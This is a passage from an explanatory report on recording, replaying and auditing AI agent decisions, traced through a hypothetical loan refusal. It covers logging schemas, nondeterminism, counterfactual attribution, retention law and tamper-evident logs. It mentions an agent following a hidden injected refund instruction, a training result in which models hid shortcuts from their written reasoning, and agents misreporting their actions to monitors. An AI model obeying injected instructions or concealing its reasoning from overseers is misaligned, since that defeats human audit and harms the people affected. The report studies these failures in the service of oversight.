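The schema's privacy default is a bigger problem. It replaces personal data with hashes, so an employee could confirm a guess that the income was 2,150 euros but couldn't read the figure. A plain hash would also give little protection, because incomes have so few plausible values that someone could hash them all. Solozobov recommends encryption instead for inputs that auditors need to read.

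The schema also lets a lender omit the identity of an officer who agrees with the software. The officer on 3 March changed nothing, so the lender could record that no override occurred and wouldn't have to identify her. The lender can avoid this gap by writing a second record for her confirmation and classifying it as a human decision, for which the schema requires the person's identifier and reason at every tier.

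Solozobov designed the schema for discrete decisions and excludes generative AI with open-ended outputs. An agent's recommendation to "approve" or "refuse" is discrete enough to fit, but the schema has no structure for the steps the agent takes before making it.

### An agent's steps and authority

Vispute and Kadam designed their Agent Execution Record around those steps. For each step, the agent records its reason, what it learned from the result, and what it will do next. If the agent changes its plan, it writes a new version that points to the step that prompted the change. The final verdict lists the steps that support it and the alternatives the agent rejected. The record also identifies the passages that entered the prompt, rather than everything the agent could have searched. This would help the lender show that the agent had read policy version 7.

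Vispute and Kadam mainly want to compare thousands of runs. For example, a lender could ask how often its agent refuses applicants whose stated income differs from the income service's figure. Answering this question from ordinary traces would mean extracting the reasons from free text.

Because the agent fills in its own record, separate programs log its tool calls, shell commands and file changes, and another program compares these logs with the record. This can catch an agent that reports a search in Montreal after sending a request for Ashburn. It can't check the agent's stated reasons, although Vispute and Kadam point out that doctors' notes and judges' opinions are also self-reported, and people still find them useful for audits.

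Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, is more concerned with whether the agent had permission to act. A policy engine checks each action and produces an evidence record:

> e(a) = (Π, D, C, R, χ, μ)

Here a is the action and Π is the whole chain of people and programs that passed authority to the agent. D is the engine's decision, and C is the set of policy clauses behind it. R records whether each enforcement system carried out the decision, χ links to related records, and μ is a signature that reveals later changes.

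Storing the clauses lets an auditor rerun the policy check and expect the same answer, because the check involves no language model. If the lender had written its debt cap as one of these clauses, the employee in November wouldn't need to find an old copy of the policy. But some rules depend on what the agent did earlier in the session, such as a ban on sending data out after reading a confidential file. The formula has no field for that history, so an auditor would have to rebuild it from earlier records.

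Tallam also wants an auditor who has only some of a workflow's records to be able to work out a set of possible actions that includes everything the agent did. More records should shrink the set. The links between records help because they show which records are missing. If the lender lost the record of the recommendation, for example, the link in the confirmation record would still show that the lost record had existed.

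### The officer's part

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough for high-risk work that people and AI share. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was supposed to do what. The proposed log therefore records transfers of authority, points where a human could step in, attempts to repair misunderstandings, and who owned the final decision. It also records what supported the system's answers and compares the system's declared role with its observed one.

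Comparing the roles would be particularly useful to the lender under Article 22 of the GDPR. It could reveal that officers confirm nearly every refusal within seconds, a pattern that no single record can show.

The proposal is an ambitious reading of Article 12, which requires logs to identify human reviewers only for biometric systems. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) gives such records a better legal basis in Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. The paper argues that a log can satisfy Article 12's recording duty without showing that effective oversight was possible.

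According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a standard from the security organisation OWASP calls for recording the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome for certain critical actions. Such a record would identify the officer but would not show what she had in front of her.

### The refusal in two records

Suppose the lender combines these ideas and writes one record for the recommendation and another for the confirmation:

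```
RECORD 4711-A: recommendation
time:            3 March 2028, 10:05
acting for:      lender > credit team > loan agent
inputs:          income 2,150 euros a month (income service, 10:04)
                 debt payments 925 euros a month (snapshot 9056)
                 score 612 (credit bureau)
rule:            policy version 7, "Monthly debt payments may not
                 exceed 40% of monthly income."
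check:           43.0%, over the cap
effect of score: unknown
output:          refuse

RECORD 4711-B: confirmation
follows:         4711-A
decided by:      officer 118, may decide loans up to 20,000 euros
screen showed:   recommendation, ratio of 43.0%, cap of 40%
available:       income figure and its source (not opened)
screen opened:   10:06:30
confirmed:       10:06:52
reason given:    "Over the cap"
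```

With these two records, an employee could quickly find out what happened and whether the refusal followed the policy. The lender could also add the missing information about what the officer looked at to its letter to the applicant. The correction on 10 March would go into a third record that refers to 4711-A, as Solozobov recommends for late information.

The effect of the score is still unknown, and adding a field for it doesn't supply the answer.

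The second record might also hurt the lender. It shows that the officer confirmed the refusal after 22 seconds without opening the income figure, which suggests that her involvement was largely symbolic. A lender that wants to argue otherwise has a reason not to log such details. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the software can track only what it displayed and an experienced officer may need a few seconds for a clear case. Solozobov likewise treats very short review times as only a partial signal and accepts that his schema can't measure whether oversight was meaningful.

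### Untested and competing formats

Nobody seems to have tested whether an investigator could resolve a real complaint using only one of these proposed records. Solozobov estimated his schema's speed from published benchmarks of other systems and plans to measure it directly. Vispute and Kadam have begun using their record with an agent that investigates IT failures, but most of their evaluation is still a plan. They argue that researchers can't study how reliable recorded reasons are until somebody records them in a consistent form. The interaction-trace paper uses as examples an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice.

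Tallam built the policy engine's core and tested it on 1,000 synthetic workflows. Reconstructions from partial records never left out an action that had taken place. Tallam also reports that the reconstructions never shrank as more records became available, which seems to conflict with the stated aim of using extra evidence to narrow the possibilities. Tallam leaves a full test with live agents to future work.

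The proposals also risk adding to the fragmentation they criticise, because each covers different parts of the loan:

| Format | Income figure | Rule | Officer's identity | Officer's screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry conventions | optional | optional, in the prompt | no field | no field |
| OPA decision log | yes, unless masked | name and version | no field | no field |
| Decision Event Schema | value or hash, from tier 2 | version | required for human decisions | could go under inputs |
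| Agent Execution Record | in the tool's output | identifier of the retrieved text | no field | no field |
| Tallam's evidence record | only if part of the checked action | clauses | only if in the chain of authority | no field |

The designers reply that their formats can work with existing tools. OPA's fields fit directly into Solozobov's schema, and companies can add their own fields. Vispute and Kadam's software can emit OpenTelemetry data alongside its own records. Tallam specifies only what a system should emit and leaves storage to whatever the company already uses.

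These replies deal with moving data between systems, but the formats also give the same words different meanings. In Solozobov's schema, the decision on 3 March is "refuse", but in Tallam's evidence record it would be "allow", because the policy engine let the agent submit its recommendation. Both entries are correct, but a program that merged them by field name would report that the lender had both allowed and refused the same application.

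## Finding out why: running the decision again or reading the model's reasoning

The record of the recommendation still has a line that nobody can fill in, "effect of score: unknown". Researchers disagree about whether and how anyone can recover such a cause afterwards. Some would run the decision again with one thing changed, while others want the agent to write down its reasons as it works. An easier and very common approach is to read the trace of the run, or have another language model read it, to identify the step that mattered.

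### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, and the software around it picks one, usually partly at random. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer.

In practice, running a model again on the same input often doesn't reproduce its output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct texts, which all began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 of the 1,000 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it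 as "New York City".

The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of a sum can change its result:

> (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
> 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Thinking Machines Lab found that reruns can give different outputs mainly because the server handles requests together in batches, and the batch size varies. The kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, split up long sums differently for different batch sizes, which can change the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that point builds on a different text. A popular explanation is that a chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order, but this isn't the main cause, since a chip that repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times got exactly the same result each time.

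The exact wording of the agent's recommendation on 3 March may therefore have depended on how busy the vendor's server was, which the lender can't see or record.

Batch-invariant kernels solve the problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a standard server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, while the batch-invariant version took 42 seconds after some improvements.

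As of 2026, anyone who runs an open-weight model can turn on deterministic inference fairly easily. The *batch invariance* page in the manual for vLLM, a popular program for serving models, lists support for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. An earlier version listed only two recent series of NVIDIA chips. SGLang, a similar program, has had a deterministic mode since 2025, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

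Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that batch-invariant kernels require new code for each operation and slow down every request, including those that don't need to be reproducible. The slowdown would matter to a lender that used one server for both loan decisions and staff emails, but the lender could run a separate server for the loans.

A lender that uses a vendor's model has fewer options. *Causal Agent Replay* notes that some leading models don't accept a temperature setting. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, sent identical requests again to a hosted model with the same seed, the number that should fix its random choices. None of the four calls reproduced the original answer, while a server they controlled reproduced all 34. Four calls is a tiny sample, and the hosted service may have ignored the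 seed. Even on its own server, the lender would need the same type of chip and software version in November as in March.

Identical wording may not matter much, because the applicant cares whether the agent recommends refusal. The lender could send the recorded prompt 100 times and count how often the agent recommends it. If the agent recommended refusal 98 times, the decision was stable. If it did so only 60 times, the refusal was partly bad luck, and the decision would clearly fail Kroll and colleagues' condition that a decision be reproducible from the policy and the inputs.

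### Checking that the re-run starts from the right place

An agent's run also depends on the software around the model, so an investigator has to restore that too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that restoring the saved situation several times and comparing how the copies behave is not always a reliable check.

The researchers saved 24 situations in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed script, not a language model, made the decisions. Restored copies of each situation always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had identical hashes, but they didn't include the software's position in its sequence of random numbers, which determined the tool failures. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the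 original run.

Two matching re-runs in November therefore don't show the lender that either one matches what happened in March. The lender has to compare each re-run with the recorded run, step by step. In this experiment, comparing only the final outcomes would have hidden the problem, because the script retried failed tools until they worked and always ended with the same result.

### Changing one thing at a time

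Counting refusals shows how stable a decision is. To find a cause, an investigator has to change something and see whether the outcome changes too. *Causal Agent Replay*, a June 2026 paper by Jaineet Shah, presents a tool that can intervene in a recorded run in five ways:

- redraw one of the agent's decisions from the same model;
- force the agent to take a particular action;
- replace the result that a tool returned;
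- edit the history that the agent sees;
- switch to another model from a chosen step onwards.

The agent then decides all the later steps again. Since its choices are partly random, the tool repeats this many times and reports how often the bad outcome occurs, with a confidence interval.

To test the effect of the credit score, the lender would rerun the decision with the bureau's score changed from 612 to, say, 700 and everything else unchanged. If refusals fell from 98 to 60 in every 100 runs, the score mattered a great deal. No format for recording decisions can provide this evidence by itself.

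Running decisions again helps when nobody knows which step to suspect. In Shah's example, a customer service agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund and follows it. The step that issued the refund looks like the cause, but it only carried out a decision made in the step before.

Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it. An irrelevant first step can therefore seem important, because the agent makes its real mistake later and might not repeat it on a second attempt. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still clearly changes the outcome, after which the agent was committed.

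Some outcomes, such as the refused loan, need two causes together. When March's values are compared with November's, the refusal required both the old income and the old cap. Changing either one alone would reverse it, so each looks fully responsible and the shares add up to 200%. The tool can instead calculate Shapley values, which average each factor's effect over every combination of the others. Here they would assign half the responsibility to the income figure and half to the cap. This split is a reasonable description of cause but not of fault, because the income figure was wrong and the 40% cap was correct on 3 March.

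In an artificial test with two joint causes and an irrelevant step, the tool gave the causes scores of 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant step roughly zero. The total was 0.909, against an exact answer of 0.91. Shah tested the method only on artificial examples like this, and the method doesn't cover real tools with side effects. If the lender re-ran the loan agent live, the agent might request another credit report on the applicant. The lender could supply the recorded answers instead, but it has none for a call that the agent makes only in the re-run.

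*CausalFlow* (2026) has another model propose several corrected versions of a step, and the agent continues from each. The step counts as responsible for the failure if any correction leads to success. This is useful for repairing software when the right answer is known, but in the loan dispute the parties disagree about whether the refusal was a failure.

Causal tests can also show whether the source of a statement matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers presented the same wrong claims either as the model's own thoughts or as messages from a user, a tool or the model's memory. The rate at which models openly corrected the claims changed by 23 to 93 percentage points. A re-run has to preserve these source labels, because an income of 2,150 euros might affect the agent differently if it comes from the income service than if the applicant wrote it on her form.

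### Why the method of re-running matters

Mahale, in his draft of September 2026, shows with a four-step chain how two sensible tests can disagree. Each of the first three steps takes the value 0 or 1 with equal probability. The fourth normally copies the second:

```
A = 0 or 1                     no effect on the outcome
B = 0 or 1                     the decisive retrieval
C = 0 or 1                     no effect on the outcome
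D = B with probability 0.9,    the tool call that acts on B
    otherwise the opposite of B
outcome = 0.5 × B + 0.5 × D
```

Suppose that in the original run A was 0 and the other steps were 1, so the outcome was 1. An investigator now redraws one step at a time and measures how far the average outcome moves. The later steps can either make fresh random choices or reuse the random numbers from the original run:

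| Step redrawn | Effect with fresh randomness | Effect with the original randomness |
|---|---|---|
| A, no effect | −0.50 | 0 |
| B, decisive | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| C, no effect | −0.05 | 0 |
| D, carries out B | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, redrawing A also redraws B. B and D are then each 1 only half the time, so the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing B has the same effect. A, which is irrelevant, and B, which is decisive, therefore get the same score of −0.50, and Mahale proves that this happens on every run of this chain. More repetitions wouldn't distinguish the two steps.

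With the original randomness, redrawing A leaves B at 1, so D doesn't change and A scores zero. Redrawing B can still change D, because D copies B.

This solution is incomplete, because even the decisive step scores zero in about one run in ten. In those runs, D's random number makes D 0 when B is 1, and 1 when B is 0. Changing B then leaves the outcome at 0.5, because B affects it in two ways that cancel out exactly. An investigator can reveal this by holding D at its original value and changing only B, which moves the average outcome by 0.25.

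Exact cancellation requires the two effects to have equal weight, and Mahale chose the weights as a worst case for his method. Partial cancellation is much easier to imagine, since a document might support approval directly and also prompt a later check to raise an objection. So finding zero effect for the credit score wouldn't prove that the agent ignored it.

Redrawing a step can also show no effect even when the step's result mattered. If the loan agent always calls the income service, redrawing its decision to call makes no difference, although the income figure that the service returned decided the case. To measure the effect of that figure, the lender would have to replace the 2,150 with a different value.

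Mahale compared his method with Shah's on 60 runs of the chain. Shah's rule picked D every time, while B had the largest effect under the original randomness in 52 runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible. The outcome became inevitable at D, but B usually had more influence on it. A lender that reports a cause to a regulator would need to specify which kind of cause it means.

Reusing randomness is harder with a real language model than with coin flips. Once one word differs, the model assigns new probabilities to the next token, and the same random number may select a different one. If 18% of the probability has shifted, the best possible method still picks the same token 82% of the time. Reusing the random number alone did much worse in Mahale's simulations, matching as little as 0.4% of the time with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The best method needs the original probabilities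 for every token, which a lender using a vendor's model may not be able to get.

Mahale also designed an experiment for a live system, to compare the steps that actually caused decisions with the steps that stand out in ordinary traces because they took longest, produced the most text or came last. He predicted that the two sets would match poorly. He published the full specification but didn't run the experiment, because he had no suitable live system. Nobody knows yet how well these methods work on real credit decisions.

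### The reasons an agent writes down

Vispute and Kadam argue that an agent should record its reasons at every step because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later. Identical actions can have different reasons, as their database example showed. A tool's answer doesn't show how the agent interpreted it. The lender's log records 612, but doesn't show whether the agent considered it poor, acceptable or irrelevant. The model's replies may include some of this information, but in a different form each time, so a program can't easily compare thousands of cases.

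Their argument is strongest against asking an agent afterwards why it did something. If an employee asked the loan agent in November, the model would write a new explanation based on the record. It would have no information about 3 March beyond what the lender saved, and the vendor may have replaced the model since then. A reason written in March at least comes from the run in question and was not written with the complaint in mind.

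However, the argument shows only that later reconstruction is unreliable, not that the original text is true, and Vispute and Kadam don't claim that it is. They warn that agents may produce plausible but empty reasons, that different models write explanations in different styles, and that asking for more reasoning may only produce more words. Some statements can be checked against a log. If an agent writes that it ruled out a network fault, its log should contain a network test. A statement such as "The score did not affect my recommendation" can't be checked this way because no log entry corresponds to it.

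*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall in openly discussed shortcuts therefore didn't show that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

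A lender could cause the same problem if its compliance team rejected any reasoning that mentioned an applicant's neighbourhood and the software company trained the agent on that feedback. The neighbourhood might disappear from the written reasoning but still influence the recommendations. Google's figures concern shortcuts in training, so the lender can't use them to estimate how often a loan agent would leave out a credit score.

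Many vendors also show deployers only a summary of a model's reasoning. A lender that stores the summary can't check it against the original reasoning, and the summary might have left out a passing remark about the score.

Written reasons are still worth keeping, mainly as possible explanations to test. If the agent wrote on 3 March that the score of 612 was a concern, the lender would have trouble telling a court that the score played no part. If the text mentions only the 43.0% ratio, the lender can run the decision again with the debt payments lowered to 800 euros, which brings the ratio to 37.2%, and the score unchanged. If the agent still often recommends refusal, the stated reason was incomplete.

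### Finding the decisive step in a trace

Reading a trace needs no special access to the model and is possible even after the vendor has retired the model. The 2025 benchmark Who&When tests how well models can find the cause of a failure from a trace. It contains failed runs by teams of agents, each labelled with the earliest mistake that caused the failure. When the benchmark was published, the best method found the step with that mistake only about 14% of the time.

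Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on short runs, averaging 9 steps, and longer ones, averaging 29. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a specialised tool that uses a language model's internal activity while the model reads the trace.

| Method | Right step, short runs | Right step, longer runs | Tested by |
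|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16% | 6% | Jin and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | Zheng and colleagues |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% | Jin and colleagues |

The two teams used different selections of runs, and Zheng and colleagues apparently had only 28 longer runs, judging by their percentages, so small differences in their results mean little. Stronger models have come out since. Still, a method that misses the decisive step in half of short runs isn't good enough to answer a complaint.

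Zheng and colleagues also found that one small model picked the right step in at most 14% of short runs when asked, while a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity found it in 48%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the classifier had learned from labelled examples, but it is still another sign that a model's text can leave out a lot of what the model has worked out.

Scores are far higher on *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failures made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error, so the step where each failure began is known. ReCast found the right step in 91% of its test cases, compared with 64% for the best prompted model that Jin and colleagues tried. But ReCast had trained on other failures from the same collection, and random guessing got 26%. *AgenTracer* likewise created or re-ran failures and trained a small model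 on them, but the model reached only 37% and 21% on the two parts of Who&When. A lender is unlikely to have thousands of labelled failures from its own agent to train on.

Letting the reviewing model investigate seems to help. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a model that could run code and tests agreed with human judges about as well as humans agree with one another (kappa 0.833, where 1 is perfect agreement). Its task was easier than finding the step that went wrong, because it mainly had to decide whether the agent or a faulty test was to blame. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's errors to other causes. A weaker model reviewing complaints for a lender might therefore blame the income service too often.

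People's accuracy is less clear. Human readers supplied the labels in Who&When, so the benchmark treats their judgments as correct by definition. Some failures can also reasonably be attributed to more than one source, as Mahale's chain shows.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp make the more basic objection that even the best reader cannot tell from a finished transcript whether a step caused the outcome or only came before it. For example, a reviewer might blame the outcome on the loan agent's failure to double-check the income, when the agent may also skip that check for applicants it approves.

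They found a similar problem in a large collection of unsafe agent runs. About 85% of the unsafe actions followed harmful content in a response from an outside service, but about 85% of the test tasks delivered the harmful content that way. After adjusting for other factors, they found no clear difference in risk between outside services and local files. Likewise, if most refusals at the lender follow a call to the income service, the reason may only be that most applications involve that call.

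Reading the trace still works well for the wrong income figure. The employee can see from the correction of 10 March which entry to doubt, and simple arithmetic shows that this entry pushed the ratio over the cap. The employee has no comparable clue pointing to the score.

### What the lender could tell the applicant about the score

Suppose the lender still has access to the same model and kept the complete prompt. It runs the assessment 100 times with the score of 612 and 100 times with a score of 700, and the agent recommends refusal 97 times and 96 times. The lender could then complete its letter honestly:

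> We repeated the assessment 100 times with your score of 612 and 100 times with a score of 700. The software recommended refusal 97 times with your score and 96 times with the higher one. We found no sign that your score had a large effect on the recommendation, but we can't rule out a small one.

The last clause is necessary because, with so few runs, a 95% confidence interval for the difference goes from about −5 to +7 percentage points. The test also measures what usually happens, not what happened inside the model on 3 March. To get closer to that, the lender would have to reuse the original randomness, and even then two effects could cancel out and produce a difference of zero.

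This may be enough for the GDPR, since the letter does roughly what the CJEU suggested for credit profiles. It fits US law less well, because Regulation B requires the lender to give the reasons that actually affected the decision.

By November the vendor may have retired the model, and a test on its successor would be evidence only about the successor. The lender could avoid this by running the comparison on the day of each refusal and storing the results with the decision. For an agent that takes two minutes per application, 200 extra runs would be expensive. The lender could instead supply the recorded tool results and repeat only the final recommendation, which took nine seconds in the example trace, but this would miss any influence the score had on the agent's earlier steps.

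## Who keeps the record, for how long, and how tampering is detected

Repeating the assessment in November requires the complete prompt from 3 March, which the lender may not have. If the agent runs on the software company's servers, that company assembled the prompt, and the lender may have received only the recommendation. A better format wouldn't solve this, because a format determines what a record contains, but not who has to keep it, when they may delete it, or how an outsider can tell whether somebody changed it.

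### One refusal, five companies

Evidence about the refused loan probably ends up in five places:

| Company | What it probably holds |
|---|---|
| Lender | the application, the policy versions, the customer file, the officer's confirmation |
| Agent's vendor | the agent's steps, prompts, tool results and software version |
| Model's vendor | the model, and perhaps recent requests and answers |
| Credit bureau | the data and model version behind the score of 612 |
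| Income service | the source of the 2,150 euros and the reason for the correction |

In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) rated how many of the six field groups in his schema different systems would fill without extra logging. He gave fixed rules five, a mix of rules and machine learning three, a machine-learning model with a human reviewer one, and a group of cooperating agents none. These ratings are his judgments, and he excluded simple agents with tightly fixed tools, so the loan agent might do somewhat better. But his account of scattered evidence fits the loan well. Each component keeps its own notes in its own format and may discard them when the task ends, and no shared number links the notes to one decision.

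A shared number is fairly easy to add. When the agent asks for the applicant's income, it can send a random request number, and the income service can return a number for its reply. If both companies store both numbers, their logs fit together:

```
lender's log:           request 9f3a27, reply R-58113
                        income 2,150 euros
income service's log:   request 9f3a27, reply R-58113
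                        source: payroll file, January
```

A random number is better than the applicant's name because it reveals nothing by itself. Systems that use OpenTelemetry can pass a trace number with each call, but an outside service may ignore it, so the lender should log the reply number too.

With these numbers, the lender can specify which record it wants to see. But the income service may refuse to show it, or may have deleted it.

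The AI Act gives the lender little help with access. Article 25(4), as amended in 2026 and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires agreements only between the provider and its suppliers, so a lender that only deploys the agent isn't a party to them. Suppliers of publicly available open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The think tank CERRE's report *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes real supply chains as often far more complex than the roles in the Act. The income service, for example, only sells a figure and neither develops nor uses the loan agent.

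The duty to keep logs is also limited to logs under a party's control, and the Act doesn't define control. The lender probably controls the agent's logs if it can export and delete them through a web page, even though they sit on the software company's servers, but probably not if it can only view a dashboard. The credit bureau may have its own logging duty, because credit scoring is itself a high-risk use. The model's vendor and the income service probably have no such duty.

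The lender therefore needs contracts that specify which fields each supplier keeps, for how long, how quickly the supplier must answer a request, and what happens to the logs if the supplier goes bankrupt. If the lender is a bank, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires its contracts with IT suppliers to let the bank recover its data when a supplier fails or the contract ends.

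A small lender has little bargaining power over a large model vendor. Solozobov accepts that an agent's operator can't force a vendor to reveal how its model reached an answer, and that his proposed extensions work only if every company cooperates. Even then, he expects four of the six field groups to be only partly filled.

A lender that runs the agent on its own servers needs no one else's cooperation to save a copy of everything it sends and receives.

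### Retention periods and the November complaint

The complaint arrives 252 days after the refusal. The table shows how long each rule would protect a record made on 3 March 2028, if the rule applied to it and the software company first sold the agent in January 2028:

| Rule | Records covered | Minimum period | Protected until | Lasts until the complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | automatic logs | six months | 3 September 2028 | no |
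| AI Act, Article 18 | technical documentation | ten years from marketing | January 2038 | yes, but it doesn't describe single cases |
| MiFID II and MiFIR | securities orders | five years | 3 March 2033 | yes |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | order memoranda, business communications | three years | 3 March 2031 | yes |
| Regulation B | application, notice and information used | 25 months from the notice | 3 April 2030 | yes |

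Of these, only the AI Act covers a European lender's loan decisions. Its ten-year period, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*, applies to documents about the system as a whole. The six-month period for logs is the only one in the table that ends before the complaint.

Six months is a minimum, however. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to keep logs for "a period appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and the text of Article 19 published by activeMind.legal uses the same words for providers. A credit agent's purpose is to decide on loans, and people can dispute those decisions for years. In Germany, for example, most civil claims expire three years after the end of the year in which they arose and the claimant learned of them. A claim over this refusal could last until the end of 2031, so a lender that deleted its logs after six months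 would have trouble explaining why that period was appropriate.

### The case for deleting sooner

Articles 19 and 26 also allow other laws to override them, particularly data protection law. The GDPR's storage limitation principle lets a controller keep data that identify a person only as long as its purpose requires. The principle sets no fixed period, so the lender has to choose one and justify it.

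There are good reasons to choose a short retention period. The lender never lent this applicant any money, and the agent's prompts may include her bank statements and details about her family. If the logs leaked in 2031, she would be harmed because of an application she made three years earlier. Under a recital to the GDPR, controllers also shouldn't keep personal data just to be able to answer possible requests. In December 2023, the CJEU ruled that the credit agency SCHUFA couldn't keep records of people's release from their debts for longer than the public insolvency register, which deleted them after six months.

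The older CJEU ruling in *Rijkeboer* (2009) favours keeping the record. The city of Rotterdam had kept a resident's data for years but deleted, after one year, its records of who had received them. The CJEU held that this was not a fair balance unless keeping those records longer would burden the city excessively, because people need to know about past uses of their data to exercise their rights. The case concerned lists of recipients under an earlier law, not decision logs, but the reasoning seems to carry over. A lender that keeps an applicant's file for years can't easily justify deleting, after six months, the evidence of how it used that file.

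The SCHUFA ruling is less of an obstacle to keeping decision logs than it looks, because SCHUFA used the old data to score people. A log that the lender opens only for complaints wouldn't affect anyone's next application.

The applicant can also ask the lender to erase her data. The lender may refuse to erase data that the law requires it to keep or that it needs for legal claims. If she asks for erasure in April, she may lose evidence she needs in November, so the lender should warn her. Under the GDPR, she can instead ask the lender to keep the data for her own legal claim and stop using them for anything else.

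A reasonable compromise is to keep a short decision record until claims expire and delete the full prompts earlier. The lender could still show the 43.0% and the 40% cap in 2031, but it couldn't re-run the assessment to test the effect of the score.

### Removing a person from a permanent log

Entries in an event log can't be changed, so deleting one applicant's data takes preparation. Solozobov lists using pseudonyms, splitting storage and revoking encryption keys as possible solutions.

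With split storage, the log contains only a reference number, and the income sits in an ordinary database from which the lender can delete it. Alternatively, the lender can encrypt each applicant's entries with a separate key and later destroy the key. This also makes old backups unreadable, which is a real advantage, since few companies can find and edit every backup. But the lender has to destroy every copy of the key, and somebody might eventually break the encryption. After either kind of deletion, the income event would look something like this:

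```
before:  event 6   income service returned 2,150 euros
after:   event 6   income service returned [not available]
```

A lender can easily delete too little. If it removes the income but keeps the debt payments of 925 euros and the ratio of 43.0%, anyone can divide the payments by the ratio to recover the income, about 2,151 euros. The deletion also has to cover the ratio, the prompt, the model's reply and any copies held by suppliers.

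Leaving a plain hash of the income in the log is also risky, because incomes are easy to guess. The lender can prevent such guessing by adding a long random number to the income before hashing it, and destroying that number along with the income.

After the deletion, the log still shows that the agent consulted the income service, that policy version 7 applied and that officer 118 confirmed the refusal. An auditor could still count refusals. But a program that replays the log can no longer calculate the ratio, and the lender cannot explain the refusal or discover that the income was wrong.

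Regulators accept these techniques only cautiously. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, the French regulator CNIL wrote that destroying keys or separately stored data can come close to the effect of erasure, but it did not treat the two as the same. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines of April 2025 still treat encrypted personal data as personal data, and advise against putting personal data on a blockchain if that conflicts with data protection principles.

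Both documents concern blockchains, where many parties hold copies that nobody can delete. A lender that controls every copy of its log is in a stronger position. Split storage is probably the safest choice, because the lender deletes the income data.

### Hash chains

In a dispute, the main evidence is often the lender's own log, which the lender can edit. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act don't mention tampering, though Solozobov reads the Act as requiring tamper-resistant logs.

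A common way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

> h_n = H(h_(n−1), e_n)

Here e_n is the nth entry, h_n is its hash and H is the hash function. For a toy version, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new figure and keep the last three digits. Starting from 0, the original log and a falsified one give these results:

| Entry | Original figure | Hash | Falsified figure | Hash |
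|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 2,150 | 150 | 2,400 | 400 |
| Monthly debt payments | 925 | 975 | 925 | 725 |
| Cap in percent | 40 | 865 | 40 | 115 |

Only the income differs, but every later hash changes too. Someone who wrote down 865 in March can tell in November that a log ending in 115 isn't the same log. (The toy function is easy to fool, since an income of 3,150 also gives 150. For a real function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.)

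If only the lender has the hashes, it can change the recorded income and recalculate the whole chain. The chain works as evidence only if somebody else holds the final hash. The lender could send that hash to an auditor or a timestamping service every night, or print it in the refusal letter.

In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a design for keeping a log on a computer that an attacker might later take over. The computer starts with a secret key, and a trusted second computer holds a copy. After each entry, the first computer replaces its key with a hash of that key and destroys the old one. An attacker who breaks in after entry 1,000 finds only the key for entry 1,001 and can't work out the earlier keys from it, so any change to earlier entries is detectable. As Solozobov points out, the attacker can still delete entries or add false ones from then on.

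The design suits a lender that fears hackers, but not an applicant who suspects the lender, because the lender controls the computer from the start and could secretly keep the first key.

### Merkle trees and transparency logs

Checking one entry in a hash chain means recalculating the hashes of everything after it, which is slow for a long log. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For the eight events of 3 March, it looks like this:

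```
                      root
              /                  \
          h1234                  h5678
         /     \                /     \
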